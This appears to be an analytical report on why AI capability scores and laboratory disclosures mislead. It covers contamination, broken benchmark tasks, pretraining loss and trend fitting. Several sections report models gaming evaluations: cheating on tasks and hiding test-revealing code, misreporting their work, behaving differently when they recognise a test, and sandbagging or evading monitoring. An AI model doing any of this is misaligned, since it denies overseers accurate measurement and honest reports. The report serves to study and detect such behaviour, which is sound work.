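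OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to recall the answers, with 15 turns for each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the task description for some tasks. In one case, Google's model did so from the task's ID alone.

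This knowledge raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and these account for 6.2 percentage points of its score. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

Questioning a model reveals contamination only if the model can recite the test material. Testers can also compare its score on public questions with its score on private ones, or on ones written after its training ended. METR found that leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of its older suite, changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5–10%, sometimes upwards, so contamination has probably had little effect on the time-horizon trend.

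The exception, Claude Opus 4.6, shows why this check is hard to interpret. The model is unusually good at the kind of machine-learning problem that appears only in the public tasks. A gap between public and private scores is strong evidence of contamination only if both sets test the same skills and are equally hard.

A developer can also raise a score without using any of the test's questions. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the paper on HCAST, METR's main source of tasks, describes each task and its length. The original suite had only six tasks of two to four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests, so training on similar contests could have lengthened a model's time horizon. The post does not show that anyone did this. Keeping the questions private would not prevent such training, because the descriptions show what to practise. The model would get better at the contests,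 but people would misread its longer horizon as general progress in software work.

### Passing without doing the task

Reward hacking also makes scores too high. METR reported in June 2025 that it was seeing increasingly clear examples of models cheating on its tasks. A year later, AISI tested five frontier models on cyber tasks, and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

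Evaluators therefore have to read what the model did, and the model's own account can mislead them. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. Claude Fable 5.2's explanations sounded honest, so peralice at first suspected a bug in the grader, but the model had misreported the numbers its code used.

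After METR's reviewers confirm that a model cheated on a flagged run, they still have to decide how to score the run. Suppose a model honestly repairs 9 of the 20 broken spreadsheets, fails on 5, and cheats on the other 6 by finding the correct totals and pasting them in. The table shows three ways to score those 6 runs, next to METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

| Cheating runs | Spreadsheet score | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon (95% interval) | Assumption |
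|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 9 of 20 (45%) | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | The model could not have done these tasks honestly |
| Count as passes | 15 of 20 (75%) | over 270 hours | It could have done all of them honestly |
| Left out | 9 of 14 (64%) | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | These tasks are no harder than the rest |

METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer.

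METR usually counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this put GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Anthropic's Mythos. Counting the same runs as passes would have made the horizon at least 24 times as long. That is 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at a doubling time of 4.3 months. Excluding those runs removed all the data on several long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

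Cheating also distorts comparisons between models, because some cheat far more than others. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published a test of reward hacking with 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These rates may not carry over to ordinary benchmarks, but if they did, a tester who didn't check for cheating would overstate the ability of Google's model much more than that of OpenAI's.

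### Broken tasks

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after an audit.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks. Separately, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

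Many of the faults make scores too low. Some hidden tests reject working repairs because they demand a specific implementation, and some descriptions leave out requirements that the tests enforce. Other tests make scores too high because they check too little and let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers chose this last fault as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks.

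If nobody could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70%, yet the best model scored 80.3%. It passed 587 tasks, but only 482 were sound by the engineers' count, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Tests that check too little could explain about 69 of those 105. The model may have guessed, remembered or copied the rest. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

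SWE-bench Verified, the older benchmark, had a similar problem. OpenAI audited 138 of its tasks that the o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score about 84%. The best models were running out of tasks they could pass, so the small rise in the best score over six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, looked like a slowdown in AI progress.

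Faulty tasks lower a weak model's score by fewer points than a strong model's. If they cap the possible score at 84%, a model that can do a quarter of the sound tasks scores 21% instead of 25%, while a model that can do all of them scores 84% instead of 100%.

### Refusals

A poor scaffold or a small budget can also make a score too low, and safeguards now often do too. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, separate programs screened every prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. Testers who used the model through Anthropic's API got a refusal for each flagged prompt, unless they chose to have the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer it instead.

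*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI published two sets of results, one with Opus 4.8 answering refused questions and one with refusals counted as failures. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and placed second with the fallback, but scored 55.56% and placed 94th without it. Neither score measures how much science Fable 5 knows, because the first includes Opus 4.8's answers and the second counts questions that never reached Fable 5 as failures. The lower score does show what a customer without the fallback would get.

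Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so refusals can sharply lower a score in one subject while barely changing a composite. Some scores are also missing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's private questions for 30 days.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, hold back, or search for an answer key it now expects to exist, so its score can overstate or understate what it can do.

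*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models tell tests from real use. It used 746 records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For each record, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would have hurt anyone. Each record's suspicion score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen test would get a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's earlier ones. Some of Anthropic's rise may come from model size, since its lowest-scoring model was the small Claude Haiku 4.5. A 2025 study summarised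 by Li and colleagues found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks, but it used different records.

These figures are closer to an upper limit than to an everyday rate, because the researchers asked the models directly. Unprompted suspicion is harder to count. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and in 80% by the end. Models can also suspect a test without writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Claude Mythos Preview's system card, reports that Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found signs of suspicion in about 29% of the records from its main behaviour tests.

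Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only 5 of 25 models complied with requests at noticeably different rates depending on whether they seemed to be observed. It cites another that found little effect when models said they were in a test. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested, with "only modest behavioral effects".

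In a small experiment from November 2026, peralice gave models a task that invited cheating, and in some runs added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, but if it holds, tests of newer models will understate how often they cheat in real use.

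Most of this evidence concerns behaviour, and models recognise safety tests more easily than capability tests. Evaluation awareness has probably therefore distorted safety results much more than coding or mathematics scores.

Some evaluators withhold results when a model says that a scenario looks like a test. Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios meant to tempt it into crimes such as blackmail, because the model had often mentioned that the scenarios looked like tests, according to the system card quoted in Willison (2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator later declined to assess another model's alignment for the same reason.

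Researchers have also adjusted a model's internal activity so that the model behaves during a test as it would with real users, but this requires access that outside testers rarely have. Li and colleagues recommend the easier step of publishing, alongside each test's results, a measure of how recognisable the test is.

### Underperforming on purpose

A model that recognises a capability test could deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. One way to check for this comes from psychologists who test whether patients are faking memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing gets about 25 right by guessing. Guessing produces a score of 15 or lower only about 1% of the time, so such a score suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them.

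The check misses a model that underperforms by always picking the first option, because that model scores about 25, like a model that doesn't know the answers. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used a contest to test whether better detection methods could work. One team trained five models, some to underperform on certain tests and others as decoys with odd but harmless habits. A second team had to identify which models were underperforming, and on which tests. In an ordinary evaluation nobody knows this, so researchers need staged cases like these to measure how often a detection method fails.

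There is little sign so far that sandbagging has lowered published scores. Anthropic found no instances when it monitored Claude Opus 5's use inside the company. But monitoring can miss sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could underperform undetected when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring.

### Errors that grow with capability

Like errors in the human times, these errors change the time-horizon trend only if they grow or shrink as models improve. If the true doubling time is $m$ months and the error factor grows $g$-fold in a year, the chart will show a doubling time of

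$$m_{\text{chart}} = \frac{12}{12/m + \log_2 g}$$

Suppose true horizons double every 4.3 months. If undetected cheating inflates measured horizons by a factor that doubles each year, $g$ is 2 and the chart shows a doubling time of 3.2 months. If models instead hide more and more of their ability, so that the ratio of measured to true horizons halves each year, $g$ is ½ and the chart shows a doubling time of 6.7 months.

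Contamination grows as a benchmark ages, so scores exaggerate progress until testers replace the benchmark. Broken tasks make scores understate progress near the top of the scale. Both problems mainly distort a benchmark's later results, and an audit or a fresh set of questions can expose them.

The effect of reward hacking on a capability trend depends on the scoring rule. If stronger models cheat more, counting cheating as success makes the trend too steep, and counting it as failure can make it too shallow, since the models might have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating. It is unclear whether stronger models do cheat more. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found only a weak tendency for models to exploit flaws more when they reason for longer, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models did well on Gray Swan's test.

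Deliberate underperformance would be the most dangerous of these errors. It requires a model to recognise a test and control what its written reasoning reveals, and both abilities are improving with each generation. A successful case would look like an ordinary low score, so a chart of scores would show a slowdown while models were becoming better at hiding what they can do.

Evaluators can compare a doubtful result with other evidence. When METR could not get a robust horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, it concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. That was a reasonable judgement about one model, but because it relied on the trend, it cannot also be used as evidence of whether the trend still holds.

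## What do laboratories disclose about their own progress?

METR's judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. Outsiders often depend on laboratories for information, because only a laboratory can see its unreleased models, how its staff use AI and how well its training runs go. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to publish much more of this information, partly because senior figures at both companies wanted the industry to slow down and needed shared measures to do that. Almost all of the published figures can change even when the models' capabilities stay the same.

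### Announced scores and feats

Selective reporting, which means publishing only the results that look good, can make a model seem better than it is even when every number is accurate. Suppose two models are equally capable, and chance decides which one scores higher on each of 20 benchmarks. Each model will win about ten. Either developer can publish only the benchmarks its own model won and show a perfect record against its rival.

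Reporting only the best of several runs also raises a model's reported score. If a model's score on a benchmark varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five runs will on average be about 2.3 points above its typical score. A developer that tries five equally good prompts and reports the best result gains those points by chance.

Wording can also make a result sound better than it is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from mid-2026, says METR found that Claude Mythos Preview "could work for 'at least' 16 hours". This confuses METR's time horizon with the time a model can keep working.

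A feat, such as solving an open problem, shows that a model can do something at least once. It doesn't show how often the model succeeds, because a company that announces one solved problem may have tried one problem or 10,000.

OpenAI's mathematics release of 6 October 2026 is more informative because the number of problems attempted is known. An unreleased model had solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), adds that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. OpenAI therefore reported solutions or progress on about 9% of them.

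That 9% would have been higher if OpenAI had picked easier problems, allowed more attempts or counted smaller advances as progress. The total of 372 also depends on the number of problems. At the same success rate, a list of 40,000 would have produced about 3,700 results.

A count made on release day can also include mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to the company's revision history as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Many of the proofs come with formal versions that a computer can check. For those, the number of attempts doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but it still matters for predicting whether the model will solve the next problem.

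Companies also announce that they have reached goals they set for themselves. In the post *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI reports that by its own measurements it now has an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no success rate, so a system that completes one such task in ten might qualify.

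### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

OpenAI publishes success rates for shorter tasks. For the September post, it used an AI classifier to examine researchers' sessions with coding agents and judge whether each agent had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person, which is also an estimate.

OpenAI published a second post, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, on 18 November. According to The Rundown AI, it gives these rates for tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in:

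| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Unlike benchmark tasks, these tasks are real work that someone wanted done. But OpenAI's staff choose what to delegate, and their choices changed over the same months. If they learned which jobs agents are good at, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved.

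The effect could be large, because agents are much better at some jobs than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). If staff delegated only these two kinds of work and the agents never improved, increasing checks from a tenth of the tasks to half would raise the overall success rate from about 30% to 52%.

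The September post reports a notable increase in the use of agents to monitor runs. It also reports that staff were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, which are harder. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this, since two three-hour tasks can differ a lot in difficulty. It is unclear whether the changing mix of tasks has made the agents' improvement look larger or smaller than it was.

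The rates also depend on which sessions count. In September OpenAI excluded sessions whose outcome was uncertain. If the classifier finds 40 successes, 40 failures and 20 uncertain cases, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data involved at least one human intervention, so a rate that includes assisted successes would be much higher than one that leaves them out.

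### Agent activity

The two posts also report how much OpenAI's researchers use agents. By mid-August, the research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. By October, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the August figure as more than three days of "research output" for each human day, but the figure measures only how long agents run. An agent that repeats a failed experiment all night adds as much to the total as one that makes a discovery in the same time. A faster model that finishes the same job in half the time adds less.

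Spending has the same weakness. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. OpenAI values this use at the list prices customers pay, so the figure would rise if staff switched to a more expensive model for the same work. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its available computing power had grown significantly.

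A drop in requests for help is better evidence that agents are useful than a rise in their running time, which staff could cause just by leaving more of them running. OpenAI's researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and the company found no sign that they were asking people elsewhere instead. One team stopped holding its help sessions.

OpenAI also surveyed 101 of its staff. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, but the trade was hypothetical and respondents did not have to act on their answers. In interviews, researchers complained about the agents' research judgement. They said that people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's Codex agent had helped produce key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. If they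 are right, agents started to contribute ideas as well as labour between one model and the next.

### Anthropic's measure of AI-led research

Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on 17 September, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. The publication covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic described its methods so that other laboratories could take the same measurements.

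Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task if Claude completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The company weights the tasks by human working time and relies partly on ratings that Claude generates.

A measure with a threshold like this can rise much faster than AI's contribution. In an extreme case, if Claude's share of every task went from 45% to 55%, the index would jump from zero to 100%. Real tasks vary, so the index rises more gradually, but many tasks may have crossed the threshold between February and August after only a modest improvement. The index also would not have shown any earlier progress below the threshold.

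The weights could instead make the index understate how much AI does. If Anthropic bases them on the hours people currently spend on each kind of work, then work that Claude takes over completely will count for almost nothing. Weights fixed at the start would avoid this, but would gradually stop reflecting what the company works on.

Claude is also the rater, so if Anthropic switches to a version that is more generous in deciding who led a task, the index will rise even if nobody works differently. Rating the February and August records with the same version would remove this effect, but not any bias that version has in both months.

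Anthropic estimates that AI leads 26% of all its research work, while OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed at 46% of the tasks they get. These figures measure different things. A laboratory that gave its agents ten easy tasks a year could have a success rate of 100% with an AI-led share close to zero.

Outsiders can check little of what laboratories disclose about their own progress. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for a separate inquiry, but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

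### The share of code written by AI

A better-known figure is the share of a company's code that AI writes, which Anthropic put at about 80% in its mid-2026 essay. It is a weak indicator of progress because the same share is compatible with very different amounts of extra work. An 80% share means five times as much code if people write as much as before and AI adds the rest, but no extra code if AI only writes what people would otherwise have written.

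More code does not necessarily mean more progress. AI models can write long programs where short ones would do, or write code for experiments that nobody needed. Anthropic's own researchers seem to think their output has grown less than the volume of code. In a poll of 130 of them, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold compared with working without AI. The State of AI, a news site, points out that this is about half the headline increase in code. The fourfold figure is a guess by people who had little recent experience of working without AI, so it may be too high or too low.

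Even a real fourfold gain in one part of the job speeds up the whole much less. If coding takes up a share $f$ of a project's time and AI makes it $k$ times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

If coding is 40% of the work and becomes ten times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of only 1.56. Even if coding were instant, the factor would be only 1.67. OpenAI made the same argument more generally in its September post, saying that as agents take over some tasks, the hardest ones to automate take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. A shortage of computing power can also hold up research.

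### Pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI disclosed a figure for its models' pretraining loss, which describes the models directly. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning to teach it to write code, solve science problems and behave as an assistant. Pretraining loss is the model's average error in predicting text after the first stage, so lower is better.

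Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model the beginning of the sentence and looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, and its exponential is called perplexity:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

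Suppose the model gives "really" a probability of 1/8, "like" 1/2 and "chocolate" 1/4. The negative logarithms are 2.08, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average is the loss, 1.39, which gives a perplexity of 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI measured them on code from its own codebase that it had held out of training. GPT-4o's loss was about 0.904 and GPT-4.5's about 0.876, which correspond to perplexities of 2.47 and 2.40. The difference compounds with each token, so over 100 tokens GPT-4.5 gives the actual code a probability about 16 times higher than GPT-4o does.

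*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

Loss avoids several problems with benchmarks. It requires no scaffold or pass mark, and the model can't improve it by hacking a scoring program. It also changes smoothly, so testers don't need a new set of harder tasks every year or two.

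Pachocki wants developers to use perplexity and other measurements not only to track progress but also to agree on common limits. Under the proposal, which Davidmanheim (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, no developer would cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. One example of a milestone is a replacement for today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

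Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of around 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but does not know what they will be. Getting from GPT-4.5's loss to 0.70 would take eight years at the pace before February 2026 and about 14 months at the pace since.

### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's loss curve. That curve also falls over time. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw serious drawbacks in using it to set a limit, above all that it misses everything models learn from reinforcement learning.

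The examples compare loss with the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's capability index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The OpenAI models in the table, from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, show a larger discrepancy:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
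| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 are far more capable than GPT-4o, with practically the same loss. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3, so a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 first.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noticed that OpenAI's curve shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet METR's time horizon grew about 60-fold between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5, an earlier model than GPT-5.2, so someone who watched only the loss would have missed most of the change.

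Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss would push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The limit would give them a reason to adjust the loss figure too, which they could do by changing how they organise training or format the test.

Lower loss doesn't always mean more correct answers, either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity can favour the less accurate of two models. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. One gives the right answer a probability of 51% every time, so it gets all ten right with an average loss of 0.67. The other gives the right answer 99% on nine questions and 40% on the last, so it gets one wrong, but its average loss is only 0.10. The second model is better calibrated on most of the questions, but anyone who needs all ten answers right would prefer the first.

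Pachocki proposed combining perplexity with other measurements, so these objections mainly apply to limits that rely too heavily on it. Kaplan suggests tracking several things instead, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Some of these would require the same measurements that are hard to interpret at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Comparing loss between companies

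A shared limit would also require companies to measure loss in the same way, which they currently do not. One obstacle is the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Loss is an average per token, so a tokeniser that splits the same text into more tokens gives a lower loss.

Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 112.5. If one company's tokeniser splits the passage into 125 tokens and the other's splits it into 175, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.64. The second model would already be past Pachocki's 0.68, although it is no better. This is a real problem for the proposal because, according to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's.

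According to Kaplan, only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable, but the tokeniser affects the slopes too. In the example, an improvement that lowers the first company's loss by 0.156 would lower the second's by only 0.111, although the percentage change would be the same. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix the problem if both companies used the same text.

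Laboratories' loss figures are not directly comparable, since each laboratory measures loss on its own code. Some text is much easier to predict than other text, and a model can improve on one kind and not another. Because an average over mixed text hides such differences, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Paloma* to measure language models separately on 546 kinds of English text and code. OpenAI's figure comes from code alone. If a company adds more code to its training data, its loss on code will probably fall faster than its loss on other text. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the training mix as one source of further gains from pretraining.

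A fair comparison of losses would need secret text that none of the companies had trained on. If a company published its test text, the text could end up in other companies' training data, and their models would then get lower losses by memorising it. An outside evaluator could hold the text and run each model on it, but would need access to versions from before reinforcement learning, which companies rarely release.

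Even the points on a single company's curve may not be comparable. OpenAI switched to a tokeniser with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz worries that the published losses may not correct for this. If they don't, the later models would look worse than they should, because a larger vocabulary usually means fewer tokens, and the curve would be too flat in that period. OpenAI also admits it had only a small amount of held-out text. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape was an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

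### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is an attractive indicator because it depends on chips and electricity, which are hard to hide. Anthropic calls computing power one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research.

Laboratories rarely publish the number for a particular model, so outsiders have to estimate it. A common rule of thumb is

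$$C \approx 6\,N D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training data. A model that uses 500 billion parameters and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations. If an outsider's guesses for $N$ and $D$ are both 50% too high, the estimate is 2.25 times too high, or about $2 \times 10^{26}$. Estimates based on a company's total supply of chips can fail too, because the company also uses chips for experiments and for serving customers.

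Kaplan disclosed that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that applied only above that level would have missed them. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which let a company train a stronger model with the same compute. On that account, compute is a poor measure of a model's ability, although Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource for research.

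Total compute can also hide changes in how a laboratory uses it. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical cyberattack capabilities. In the following week, compute for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved other projects onto the freed chips. Those projects offset about 85% of the drop, so total compute barely changed despite the sharp cut in work on OpenAI's most closely restricted model.

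## Is AI progress speeding up?

Faster progress would appear as a steeper line on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and as a shorter doubling time on METR's time-horizon chart. The laboratories' figures on their own research matter most for judging whether AI is now helping to speed up AI progress.

### Finding a bend in a trend

To look for a change of pace, analysts fit the data twice, first with one straight line and then with two lines that join at a breakpoint:

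$$C(t) = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\; t - \tau)$$

Here $C$ is capability, $t$ is the date in years and $\tau$ is the breakpoint. Capability rises by $b$ points a year before the breakpoint and by $b + c$ points a year after it. The fitting program searches for the breakpoint that gives the smallest errors. If $b$ and $c$ are both 13, the pace doubles from 13 to 26 points a year.

A bent line always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, because setting $c$ to zero makes it straight. A slightly better fit therefore doesn't show that progress is speeding up. Analysts either require a large improvement in fit or fit both lines to early data and see which predicts the later data better.

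A real change also takes time to show. In the example, capability is only about 1 point above the old line one month after the pace doubles, and about 3 points above after three months. If models typically land 2 points above or below the trend, the first one or two after the breakpoint provide almost no evidence of the change. By six months the gap is 6.5 points, large enough to see clearly despite that variation.

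Ho and colleagues tested this method on simulated benchmark scores, where they knew whether progress had really sped up. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if progress had sped up across all models. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it eightfold made detection take about four times as long, while a larger acceleration was hardly any quicker to detect.

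The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations where the pace never changed, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. An analyst who initially sees a 20% chance that the pace has doubled should raise that to only about 40% after an alarm, even if the method never misses a real doubling. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

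On real data, the paper reports that the best models began improving faster in April 2024, going from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on its scale. That is 1.95 times as fast, just short of the twofold change the test was set to detect.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. It fitted eight trend shapes to the data, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date, and judged them mainly by how well they predicted the next six months. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the ECI, Epoch AI puts the frontier's pace at 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning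 models.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration.

AI progress in mathematics and programming almost certainly sped up in 2024, when AI agents were still too weak to have caused it. It is less clear whether progress sped up again from late 2025, this time because of AI.

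### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR investigated whether AI progress was speeding up at Anthropic and published its assessment on 5 November 2026. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. They reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

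The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. It can reflect progress that is not yet public, but outsiders cannot reproduce it. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

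METR drew on more than the AECI to conclude that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. This range is wider than the AECI's interval because it also reflects doubts that a statistical fit leaves out.

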